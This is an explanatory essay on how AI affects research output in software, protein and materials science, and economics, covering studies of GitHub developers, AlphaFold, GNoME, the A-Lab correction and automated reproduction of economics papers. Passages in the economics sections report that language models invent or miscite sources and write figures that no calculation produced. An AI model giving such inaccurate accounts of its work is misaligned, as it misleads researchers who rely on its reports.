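Programmers write lines of code in files, save the changes as commits, group commits into pull requests, and eventually publish a release for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

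| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
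| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180 per cent rise in coding activity corresponds to the 2.8 times for commits, and the 30 per cent rise to the 1.3 times for releases. The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe what happened to any one group. The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. Autocomplete raised commits by 85 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 21 per cent among the most active.

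People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who took up Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits. Busy periods could therefore explain some of AI's apparent effect, but probably not most of it.

Any measure of acceleration based on output depends on which output is counted. A company could use these results to claim that AI makes programmers 17 times as productive, while a customer waiting for new versions would see a gain of about 30 per cent. Counting academic papers has a similar weakness, because most of the work of checking and using a paper comes after publication. Once that work is included, the gain will shrink by different amounts in different fields, and it could shrink more where people have no tests to run.

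Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by $A$ and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how much a stage depends on input from the stage before, and $\rho$ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with $\theta = 0.75$ and $\rho = -3$, so extra code is a poor substitute for effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 54 per cent rise in files, compared with a measured rise of 51 per cent. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9 per cent rise in releases, close to the measured 10 per cent. With these values, even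 unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

That limit holds only if people move none of the hours they save on writing code into reviewing and testing, though they surely would move some. It also applies only to a tool that just writes code. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests well above the formula's predictions, probably because they help with the later stages too. As agents take over more of those stages, the shrinkage could decrease.

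It isn't clear how much of the recent growth comes from better models and how much from practice. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out. Demirer et al. therefore credit better models. He et al. found that gains grew as each developer used AI more, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. When they added a made-up model release to their analysis, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

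### Review and use

Code review came under the most strain at the company He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Open-source projects may have even less human checking. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else.

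Less human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues summarise earlier research on maintenance, which is divided. Some studies found that AI-written code was more complex or needed more rework, but in one controlled experiment developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

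Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores and found more releases but no matching rise in use. Apple's App Store had been getting 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month, and by April 2026 it was getting about 100,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. Releases in Google's Android store recovered a little after a long decline, and those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate. But in the three stores with usage data, the total number of downloads or ratings that new programs received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

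The new apps may be worse than the old ones, or people may have no more time to try new apps than before. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and also leave out software that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing apps, which make up much of a professional programmer's work.

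## AI in protein and materials science

Unlike software tests, laboratory measurements of proteins and materials can take months, so researchers use AI to predict the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists now use it routinely. GNoME, also from DeepMind, predicts which crystals are stable, but chemists have questioned how many of its predictions are new or useful.

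### How AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Predicting the shape is hard because even a chain of 100 amino acids could fold in about $10^{47}$ ways.

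AlphaFold had an unusually good set of known protein structures to learn from. Biologists have deposited measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1972, and since the 1990s they have had to do so before publishing. The archive covers about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 per cent of those whose sequences are known. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method* cites an expert estimate that recreating the archive would cost $15 billion.

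AlphaFold2, the version that made the breakthrough, trained on these structures directly. Training adjusted the model's weights to reduce the difference between its predicted structures and the measured ones. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning because the developers can show the model the right answer.

The program also uses evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a matching change in the other, so the two tend to vary together across species. AlphaFold compares related sequences to find such pairs. It then makes the distances between amino acids consistent (if A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, A can't be 12 from C) and turns them into a three-dimensional structure, which it refines several times. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, improved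 it further by using a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures and adding the most confident predictions to the training data. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

### The CASP contest

A model trained on a public archive may have memorized the answers. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids this by using structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams usually get three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

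The main score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines, is

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within $d$ ångströms of its measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If a prediction places 60 per cent of them within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores about 84.

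In CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, a level that CASP's assessors had long treated as equal to experimental accuracy. Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

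By 2024, scores for predicting the structures of single proteins had stopped rising, probably because the measurements aren't exact enough to show further improvement. But Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that almost all predictions for RNA were poor unless someone had already measured a similar structure, and that AI did no better than older methods. Laboratories can check RNA structures with the same instruments they use for proteins, so a lack of checking doesn't explain the difference. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive of measured structures contains far fewer RNA examples to learn from, although RNA may also be harder to predict.

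Many proteins also change shape as they work, and CASP's entrants rarely predicted the alternative shapes accurately. They did especially badly at predicting how strongly a possible drug molecule would bind to a protein. Their best rankings had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured order, so they put roughly 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving the entrants the measured structures didn't help. A drug designer who knows a protein's exact shape still has to test which molecules bind to it.

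### What AlphaFold changed in biology

DeepMind released AlphaFold's first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which biologists measured new structures hardly changed through early 2024. Some specialists may have carried on with the work they knew, but they also had good reasons to keep measuring. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show its shape when a drug or another protein is attached. AlphaFold also clearly misplaces about 10 per cent of the amino acids whose positions it predicts with very high confidence.

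Biologists also used the predictions to make their experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work out its structure from how the rays scatter. This is easier if they can start from a similar known structure, but many unusual proteins don't have one. By early 2024, researchers who solved such proteins from a starting structure used an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

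Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 per cent more measured structures. This seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's result, but both could be true if the most productive researchers were more likely to take up AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson can't rule this out and treat their result as an association. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab says in *Impacts of AI in science* that it kept full control of the analysis. As in software, the size of the gain depends on the measure, and AlphaFold users published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

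Hill and Stein have better evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study. They followed nearly 550,000 important proteins, of which about 8 per cent already had a measured structure. A predicted structure added little for these proteins but a lot for the rest, so if AlphaFold mattered, research on the rest should have grown faster. Excluding papers that reported structures, the number of papers about proteins without a measured structure rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the number about proteins with one, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Expert curators had selected the papers for the strength of their evidence, so this is a better sign of progress than a raw count. But some biologists may have just switched from one group of proteins to the other, in which case protein research as a whole sped up by less.

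One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. Her team then proposed that this protein forms a complex with two others, and confirmed it with further experiments.

There is less evidence of an effect on medicine. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, had said that AlphaFold would "change medicine". Drug researchers first establish that a protein matters in a disease, then look for molecules that bind to it and test the best ones in animals and finally in people. Hill and Stein found no increase in published binding experiments on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists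 still know too little about what these proteins do to choose them as drug targets. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical research, but the researchers who used it saw no significant increase in such citations. Drug development normally takes 10 to 15 years, so it is too early to know how many approved drugs AlphaFold will lead to.

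### Designing new proteins

AI can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking two versions of the company's Claude model to design small proteins that would bind to 15 targets. Claude ran existing specialist design programs, chose where on each target the new protein should attach, and picked which designs to make. Two outside companies then produced and tested them.

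Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound, but none of the 90 designs for the other, a bacterial protein, was confirmed to bind. The success rate ranged from 22.6 to 35.1 per cent depending on the model and the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic calculates is typical. That comparison is loose because other projects chose different targets, and most of Anthropic's were standard, well-studied ones. Still, these laboratory results are much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction that the designs should work.

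Claude took one or two days to do work that can take a specialist weeks, but the laboratory tests still took weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that binding is only an early step towards a drug. Proteins of this kind are also not yet a standard type of medicine.

### GNoME's crystals

DeepMind announced GNoME in November 2023. It searches for crystals whose atoms wouldn't release energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of -1.0 electronvolts per atom relative to the pure elements, and a new crystal, A₃B, is proposed. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, for an average energy of -0.5 per atom. A₃B is stable against this alternative if its calculated energy is -0.6 per atom, but it should tend to break down if that energy is -0.4.

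GNoME's neural network quickly estimated the energies of a huge number of candidate crystals. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checked the promising ones, and the results were used to train the network further. A crystal that passed this check could still turn out to be unstable if someone finds a competing compound that wasn't included in the comparison. A chemist also can't work out from the energy how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

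DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new structures, including 380,000 that it classified as stable. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on automated science, says that outside teams have made 736 of the stable ones, or about one in 500. The book says they did this after GNoME was announced, but DeepMind's original paper already gave the same figure, for materials that others had made independently. The 736 therefore support GNoME's predictions but don't show that anyone made a new material because of them.

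The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Stability helps rule out bad candidates, but a stable crystal may still conduct electricity poorly, contain elements too rare or radioactive to use, or closely resemble a known material.

### The A-Lab dispute

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from its A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted compounds. Its targets came from stability calculations by DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Software chose recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The software then analyzed X-ray data from the products and used the results to plan further attempts. According to the original abstract, reproduced by QxMD, the A-Lab made 41 "novel compounds"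 from 58 targets in 17 days.

Chemists objected within days. The software identified a powder by comparing its X-ray pattern with the pattern a proposed crystal should produce. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, argued that many of these matches were too poor to support the claimed identifications, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

In a 2024 analysis, Leeman and colleagues also disputed the claim that the materials were new. The calculations assumed that each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals, similar metals often share positions at random. The A-Lab could therefore make a known, disordered compound and misidentify it as the new, ordered one that the calculations predicted. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

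Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, posted further data in December 2023 that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. After a manual re-analysis, the team counted 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63 per cent instead of 71. According to a summary of *Author Correction An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. "Inorganic materials" replaced "novel materials" in the title, and the team explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science.

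Robots made 36 intended compounds in 17 days, which is still a real achievement in automated chemistry, but the correction removes the main reason to call the work discovery. Even a perfect X-ray identification shows only what the robot made, much as a proof checked in Lean shows only that the formal statement is true, even if the theorem was mistranslated. Someone still has to search the literature to find out whether the compound is new.

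### Cheap predictions and slow tests

AlphaFold had the advantage of training and testing against laboratory measurements, whereas GNoME relied mostly on calculated energies for both training and checking its predictions. Calculated stability is a proxy, which researchers check because it is much easier to check than what they want to know.

An accurate proxy can still mislead people who search through enough candidates. Suppose 1,000 out of a million proposed crystals would really work, and a calculation correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the good and the bad ones. It will accept 990 good crystals and 9,990 bad ones, so only 9 per cent of the accepted crystals will work. Laboratory tests can separate them, but a single laboratory working at the A-Lab's original pace would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. More laboratories could share the work, and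 chemists would try the most promising candidates first, but they would still have to test separately whether the crystals are useful.

In protein science, the same difficulty arises at a later stage. A laboratory can confirm within weeks that a designed protein binds to its target, but not that it will help a patient. Medical AI in general undergoes many more easy tests than demanding ones. According to R&D World's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, only 5 per cent of the 500-plus clinical AI studies in one review used real clinical data, while almost half used questions like those in an exam.

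Natural science is therefore only partly checkable, and AI tends to help most with the parts that are cheap to test and have plenty of past measurements. Researchers can make more of it checkable by paying to collect data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite OpenBind, a British project that aims within five years to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. The data could help AI with a task it did badly in 2024, but wouldn't shorten clinical trials.

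Automation may also speed up laboratory work. In the second part of its 2026 report, Anthropic gave Claude the raw data from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Claude finished both analyses within 23 minutes and found a purity of 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. Chemists usually need 30 to 60 minutes, but the laboratory's report had come four days after the first measurement, partly because such work has to be queued. This was a single routine sample, so it doesn't show how often Claude would make mistakes.

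*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks them for errors, but still needs an expert to supervise it. Ceder expects much more from automated laboratories and told Scientific American, "I don’t think people know what’s about to hit them" (*The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*).

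### The Toner-Rodgers paper

For a few months, economists seemed to have direct evidence of how much AI speeds up materials research. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper claiming that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory but made its scientists less happy. Major newspapers covered it, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism.

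TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits* reports that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor. They passed these on to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the source or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT hasn't published the details of its review, so the public doesn't know exactly what went wrong.

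By then, researchers were already discussing the paper widely in work on AI and science. Its findings are not evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials research. Other economists had found the results plausible but had no public archive or blind contest to check them against.

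## AI in economics and political science

Economists and political scientists can check a good deal of their work. Leading journals in both fields now ask authors to publish their data and code, so anyone can run the code and check whether it produces the numbers in the paper. Checking whether those numbers reflect a causal effect is much harder, because that depends on what would have happened without the supposed cause.

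### The steps of an empirical study

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment. No program can determine whether this is the right question to spend two years on. A colleague can check her data against the original records, but not whether people answered the employment survey truthfully. The colleague can also rerun her code in an afternoon. She then needs causal identification, the reasoning that lets her claim that the law caused a change and didn't just coincide with it. Interpreting the result includes judging whether it would hold in other states and whether the lost jobs outweigh the higher pay. Finally, other economists have to accept the result, which can take decades and doesn't guarantee that it is true.

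Identification is where checking gets difficult. Say state A raises its minimum wage and neighbouring state B doesn't. The share of teenagers with jobs falls from 40 to 38 per cent in A and from 42 to 41 per cent in B. A standard method called difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's:

$$(38-40)-(41-42) = -1$$

By this calculation, the law reduced teenage employment by one percentage point. A computer can check the subtraction, but the conclusion is right only if employment in A would also have fallen by one point without the law. If a large employer in A closed that year, and employment would have fallen by two points anyway, the law had no effect and the estimate is wrong, even though the code is correct.

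Economists look for indirect evidence on this. They can check whether employment in the two states moved together in earlier years, or run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation on people the law shouldn't affect, such as well-paid workers in their fifties. If the law seems to reduce their employment too, the comparison is flawed. But passing the test doesn't prove that the comparison is sound. Randomised experiments avoid most of this difficulty because chance decides who gets the treatment, but governments rarely set minimum wages at random.

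AI agents already do some of these steps well. Afonso, Galiani and Gálvez, in *Deep Research on a Loop*, had agents update a database of tax breaks for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. The agents found 129 sources and filled in all 22 descriptive fields, but left documented gaps in the six kinds of numerical estimate. The run cost about as much as a few hours of a research assistant's time.

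AI-written econometric code can run without crashing and still give wrong results. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots. Agents removed almost all of the failures where the script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of those where it runs and returns a wrong number. This makes sense because an agent that sees an error message can try again, but a wrong unemployment rate looks much like a right one.

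In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, political scientist Pepinsky (2026) finds that agents are excellent at writing and running code, but that language models still invent sources or cite real ones that don't support the claim. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) proposes that, for identification, the economist should choose the statistical method and the agent should run it and report the diagnostic tests.

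### Who uses coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March. Of these, 81 per cent had tried AI in their research, but only 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39 per cent among economists, 25 per cent among political scientists, 6 per cent in public health and in communication, and 4 per cent in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Of the agent users, 97 per cent had AI write code for them, while only a third of all AI users had ever asked it to draft prose.

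Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered them accounts on its own Claude service, so those who were curious about AI had more reason to reply, and the true rate of use was probably much lower. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Charles Yang (2026) found that about 2.1 per cent of scientists whose researcher profiles link to GitHub used Anthropic's coding agent in February. Economists and social scientists had the highest rate of any field, at up to 3.4 per cent. His count covers one product and probably misses people who keep their code private, but the gap between his rates and the Anthropic study's is hard to explain by measurement alone.

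Agent users reported posting about 75 per cent more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, or roughly half a paper more each. They also started about 10 per cent more empirical projects and submitted more grant proposals, but they did not submit more papers to journals. This may be because agents had only recently become good and a paper can take years to reach a journal. Or agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing it, which would resemble software development, where AI increases lines of code more than releases.

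None of this shows that agents made anyone more productive. Early adopters may already have been writing more papers than others, and the survey didn't measure the papers' quality. A randomised experiment could settle the first point. Anthropic is running one that gives some researchers access to its agent, but it had no results when the survey came out in May.

The respondents seem to distinguish between output and progress. Most of them (88 per cent) gave AI's effect on researchers' ability to write publishable papers a rating above 5 out of 10, but 70 per cent were more optimistic about its effect on this ability than about whether AI would make the social sciences better.

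### Rerunning published studies

A reproduction reruns a study's original code on its original data to check whether it produces the published numbers. It is the closest thing the social sciences have to a problem with an answer key. A robustness check changes some part of the analysis, such as the years it covers, to see whether the result still holds.

People found many problems in published papers before AI agents were good at checking them. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, organised checks of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The checkers could fully reproduce more than 85 per cent of the papers, but found coding errors in about a quarter. Across 5,511 re-analyses, about 70 per cent of results held up. In the version published in *Nature*, Brodeur (2026) reports that more experienced teams found that a smaller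 share of results held up.

The best trial of AI in this work is already old, since it was run in 2024. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, find coding errors in it and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were trusted not to read the paper, data or code themselves.

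| Result | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Access to ChatGPT reduced the number of major errors that teams found by more than half, although these teams reproduced results about as often as people working without it. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable, and spotting it often requires knowing what the study is trying to measure. Some teams may have relied on ChatGPT to find these errors. The difference in the number of minor errors found could be due to chance.

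These teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which couldn't work through a large folder of files the way current agents can, so the 37 per cent doesn't show what AI can do now. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an automated workflow that finds a study's files, rebuilds the software the study needs, runs the code and compares the results with the published tables. The workflow obtained usable files for 251 of 384 studies sampled from the top three political science journals, and fully reproduced 237 of those 251 (94.4 per cent).

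Missing files were the main obstacle to reproducing papers. The share that the workflow could fully reproduce rose from 29.6 per cent before the journals adopted transparency rules to 79.8 per cent afterwards. Political scientists made their field easier to check by changing what authors must share, much as biology did when researchers had to deposit their protein structures.

A harder test withholds the code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) gave agents the data and the description of the methods for 48 papers and had them write the analysis themselves. An agent's numbers may differ from the published ones because the description is incomplete, since a few pages of text can't record every decision in a package that averages 5,599 lines of code. They may also match because the model saw the paper or its code in training. To check for this, the researchers added ten papers from the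 *Economic Journal*, five published before August 2025 and five published later, which the models were less likely to have seen.

In the largest effort so far, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz and the economists Andrews and Shapiro ran AI on 4,452 replication packages from the five leading general economics journals (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, 2026). It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 per cent). Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and the working paper hasn't gone through peer review.

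A flag is only a reason to check a paper, so this doesn't mean that 78 per cent of top economics papers are wrong. A flag may point to a single mismatch in a long appendix rather than a mistaken conclusion. False alarms can also inflate the figure. If the software misread one number in every hundred, it would flag about 63 per cent of error-free articles that report 100 numbers each ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). People have to check a random sample of the flags to find out how many are real.

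The workflow also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 per cent. This percentage can mislead when the estimate is close to zero. If a policy seems to raise employment by 0.1 percentage points, and dropping one county makes it 0.25, the estimate has changed by 150 per cent but the effect is still negligible. If the estimate goes from 5 points to -1, the paper's conclusion is in doubt. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the change matters in each case.

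In 496 articles, AI made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. It also proposed extensions to 923 articles. The value of these extensions is harder to judge, and Schwartz's experience in other sciences suggests some caution. His essay for Anthropic, *Claude-shaped science* (2026), describes how Claude applied his calculation tools across many fields. The results were often correct but unremarkable until specialists steered Claude towards questions they cared about. According to NDTV Profit, Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones.

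### Different answers from the same data

A successful reproduction shows only that the code produces the published number. The authors may still have chosen the wrong analysis, and competent people often disagree about which analysis is right.

The classic demonstration is *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The teams used different statistical models and adjusted for different variables, such as a player's position or league.

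Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) later had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found clearly negative effects, others found clearly positive ones, and many found no clear effect. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the disagreement. A reader who saw only one of the analyses could not tell how much the answer depended on the team, even if the code were perfectly reproducible.

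Hiring 73 teams for every question is impractical, but AI agents can do something similar with a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of choices. Five decisions with three options each give 243 analyses. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents ran 62,409 analyses for 323 finance papers, an average of 193 per paper, which few people would have had the patience to do by hand.

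The agents also rated how valid each option was, and 62 per cent of the analyses used only options with the top rating. For 173 of the papers, leaving out the other analyses did not change the share that supported the finding. For many of the remaining papers, the share depended at least a little on which options counted as valid, a judgement about economics that the agents made themselves.

Their work needed a lot of correction. A separate auditing agent examined 271 of the reproductions and found at least a minor error, or a mismatch it couldn't resolve, in 201 of them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which put published studies through a similar process, recorded five errors serious enough to block the work and 41 other major ones across ten assessments. The agents fixed these or ruled on them before anyone read the results. The same project rejects any number in a report that an audited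 script didn't produce, a sensible rule because a language model can write down a plausible figure that no calculation produced.

Even when all the analyses are carried out correctly, it isn't obvious what to conclude from them. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, says this is the question that AI makes more pressing. If 160 of 243 analyses find that the minimum wage had no effect, this doesn't mean that there is a two-thirds chance of no effect. Suppose the minimum wage reduces employment by forcing some restaurants to close. An analysis that adjusts for the number of restaurants compares places with equally many still open, and so misses part of the job loss. If two of the three options for adjusting the data include the number of restaurants, then 162 of the 243 analyses share this mistake,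 and a majority vote favours the wrong answer. Researchers can tell which third of the analyses avoids the mistake only by reasoning about how the law works.

Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who work separately, because copies of one model have the same training and may share the same habits. Anthropic raises the possibility that AI's "distinctive analytical choices" could shape how people understand the economy and society.

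### Searching for a significant result

The same speed makes it easier for researchers to cheat or to fool themselves. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one significant result, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. A doctoral student might once have spent a month on those 20 tests. An agent can run thousands overnight, and the researcher may report only the one that gave the desired result.

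The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's working paper *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) starts from the premise that agents widen this hidden freedom and proposes a way to control it. The system logs every version the agent tries, then tests the best ones on data that was unavailable to the agent during its search. In the example task, which was to combine several economic forecasts into a better one, independent agent searches found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks.

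Testing results on held-back data works well for forecasts because a prediction that only fitted noise will usually fail on new data. It works less well for causal claims because it can expose a chance result but not a bad comparison. In the minimum wage example, the bias came from comparing two states whose economies were diverging. If the economist had set aside half of the teenagers in both states and tested her result on them, she would have found the same one-point drop, because the closed factory affected both halves. The log is more useful here because a reviewer can at least see how many analyses the agent ran before it found the one in the paper.

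### Project APE

David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich is trying to automate the entire research process. According to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the lab created Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) because most policies are never rigorously evaluated. An agent built on Claude picks a question, downloads public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. According to the lab's *Project APE* page, 11 models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts and check code, and no model evaluates its own work.

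Each paper then enters a tournament with published papers from top economics journals. A judge model reads two papers at a time, without being told which is AI-generated, and picks the better one. It is instructed to reward new questions and credible identification, and to penalise failed placebo tests and shallow analysis.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, an outside study, analysed the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April. The human papers had a mean rating of 1743 and the AI papers 1263. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which the expected share of wins depends on the difference between two players:

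$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(1743-1263)/400}} \approx 0.06$$

An average AI paper should therefore beat an average human one about 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is very demanding, because most papers by human economists come nowhere near being published in a top journal and would presumably often lose too.

No economist has judged the comparison. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, which relies on what each paper reports. It can detect that a paper includes a placebo test, but it can't independently check whether state A's employment would have fallen anyway. It may also recognise the published papers from its training data, in which case hiding the authors' names wouldn't make the judging blind. The tournament is good evidence that AI can produce complete papers in large numbers, but only weak evidence of how many are right. The lab publishes its code, data and failed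 attempts, so economists could check a random sample.

Zampa also found that AI papers scored higher when economists had already written a lot about their topics. The human papers showed no such pattern, which suggests that the cause isn't just the judge giving higher scores to familiar topics. But with only 41 human papers, Zampa could easily have missed a real pattern. If the finding holds, automated evaluation will be least reliable for policies that nobody has studied, which are the project's main targets.

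### Simulated respondents

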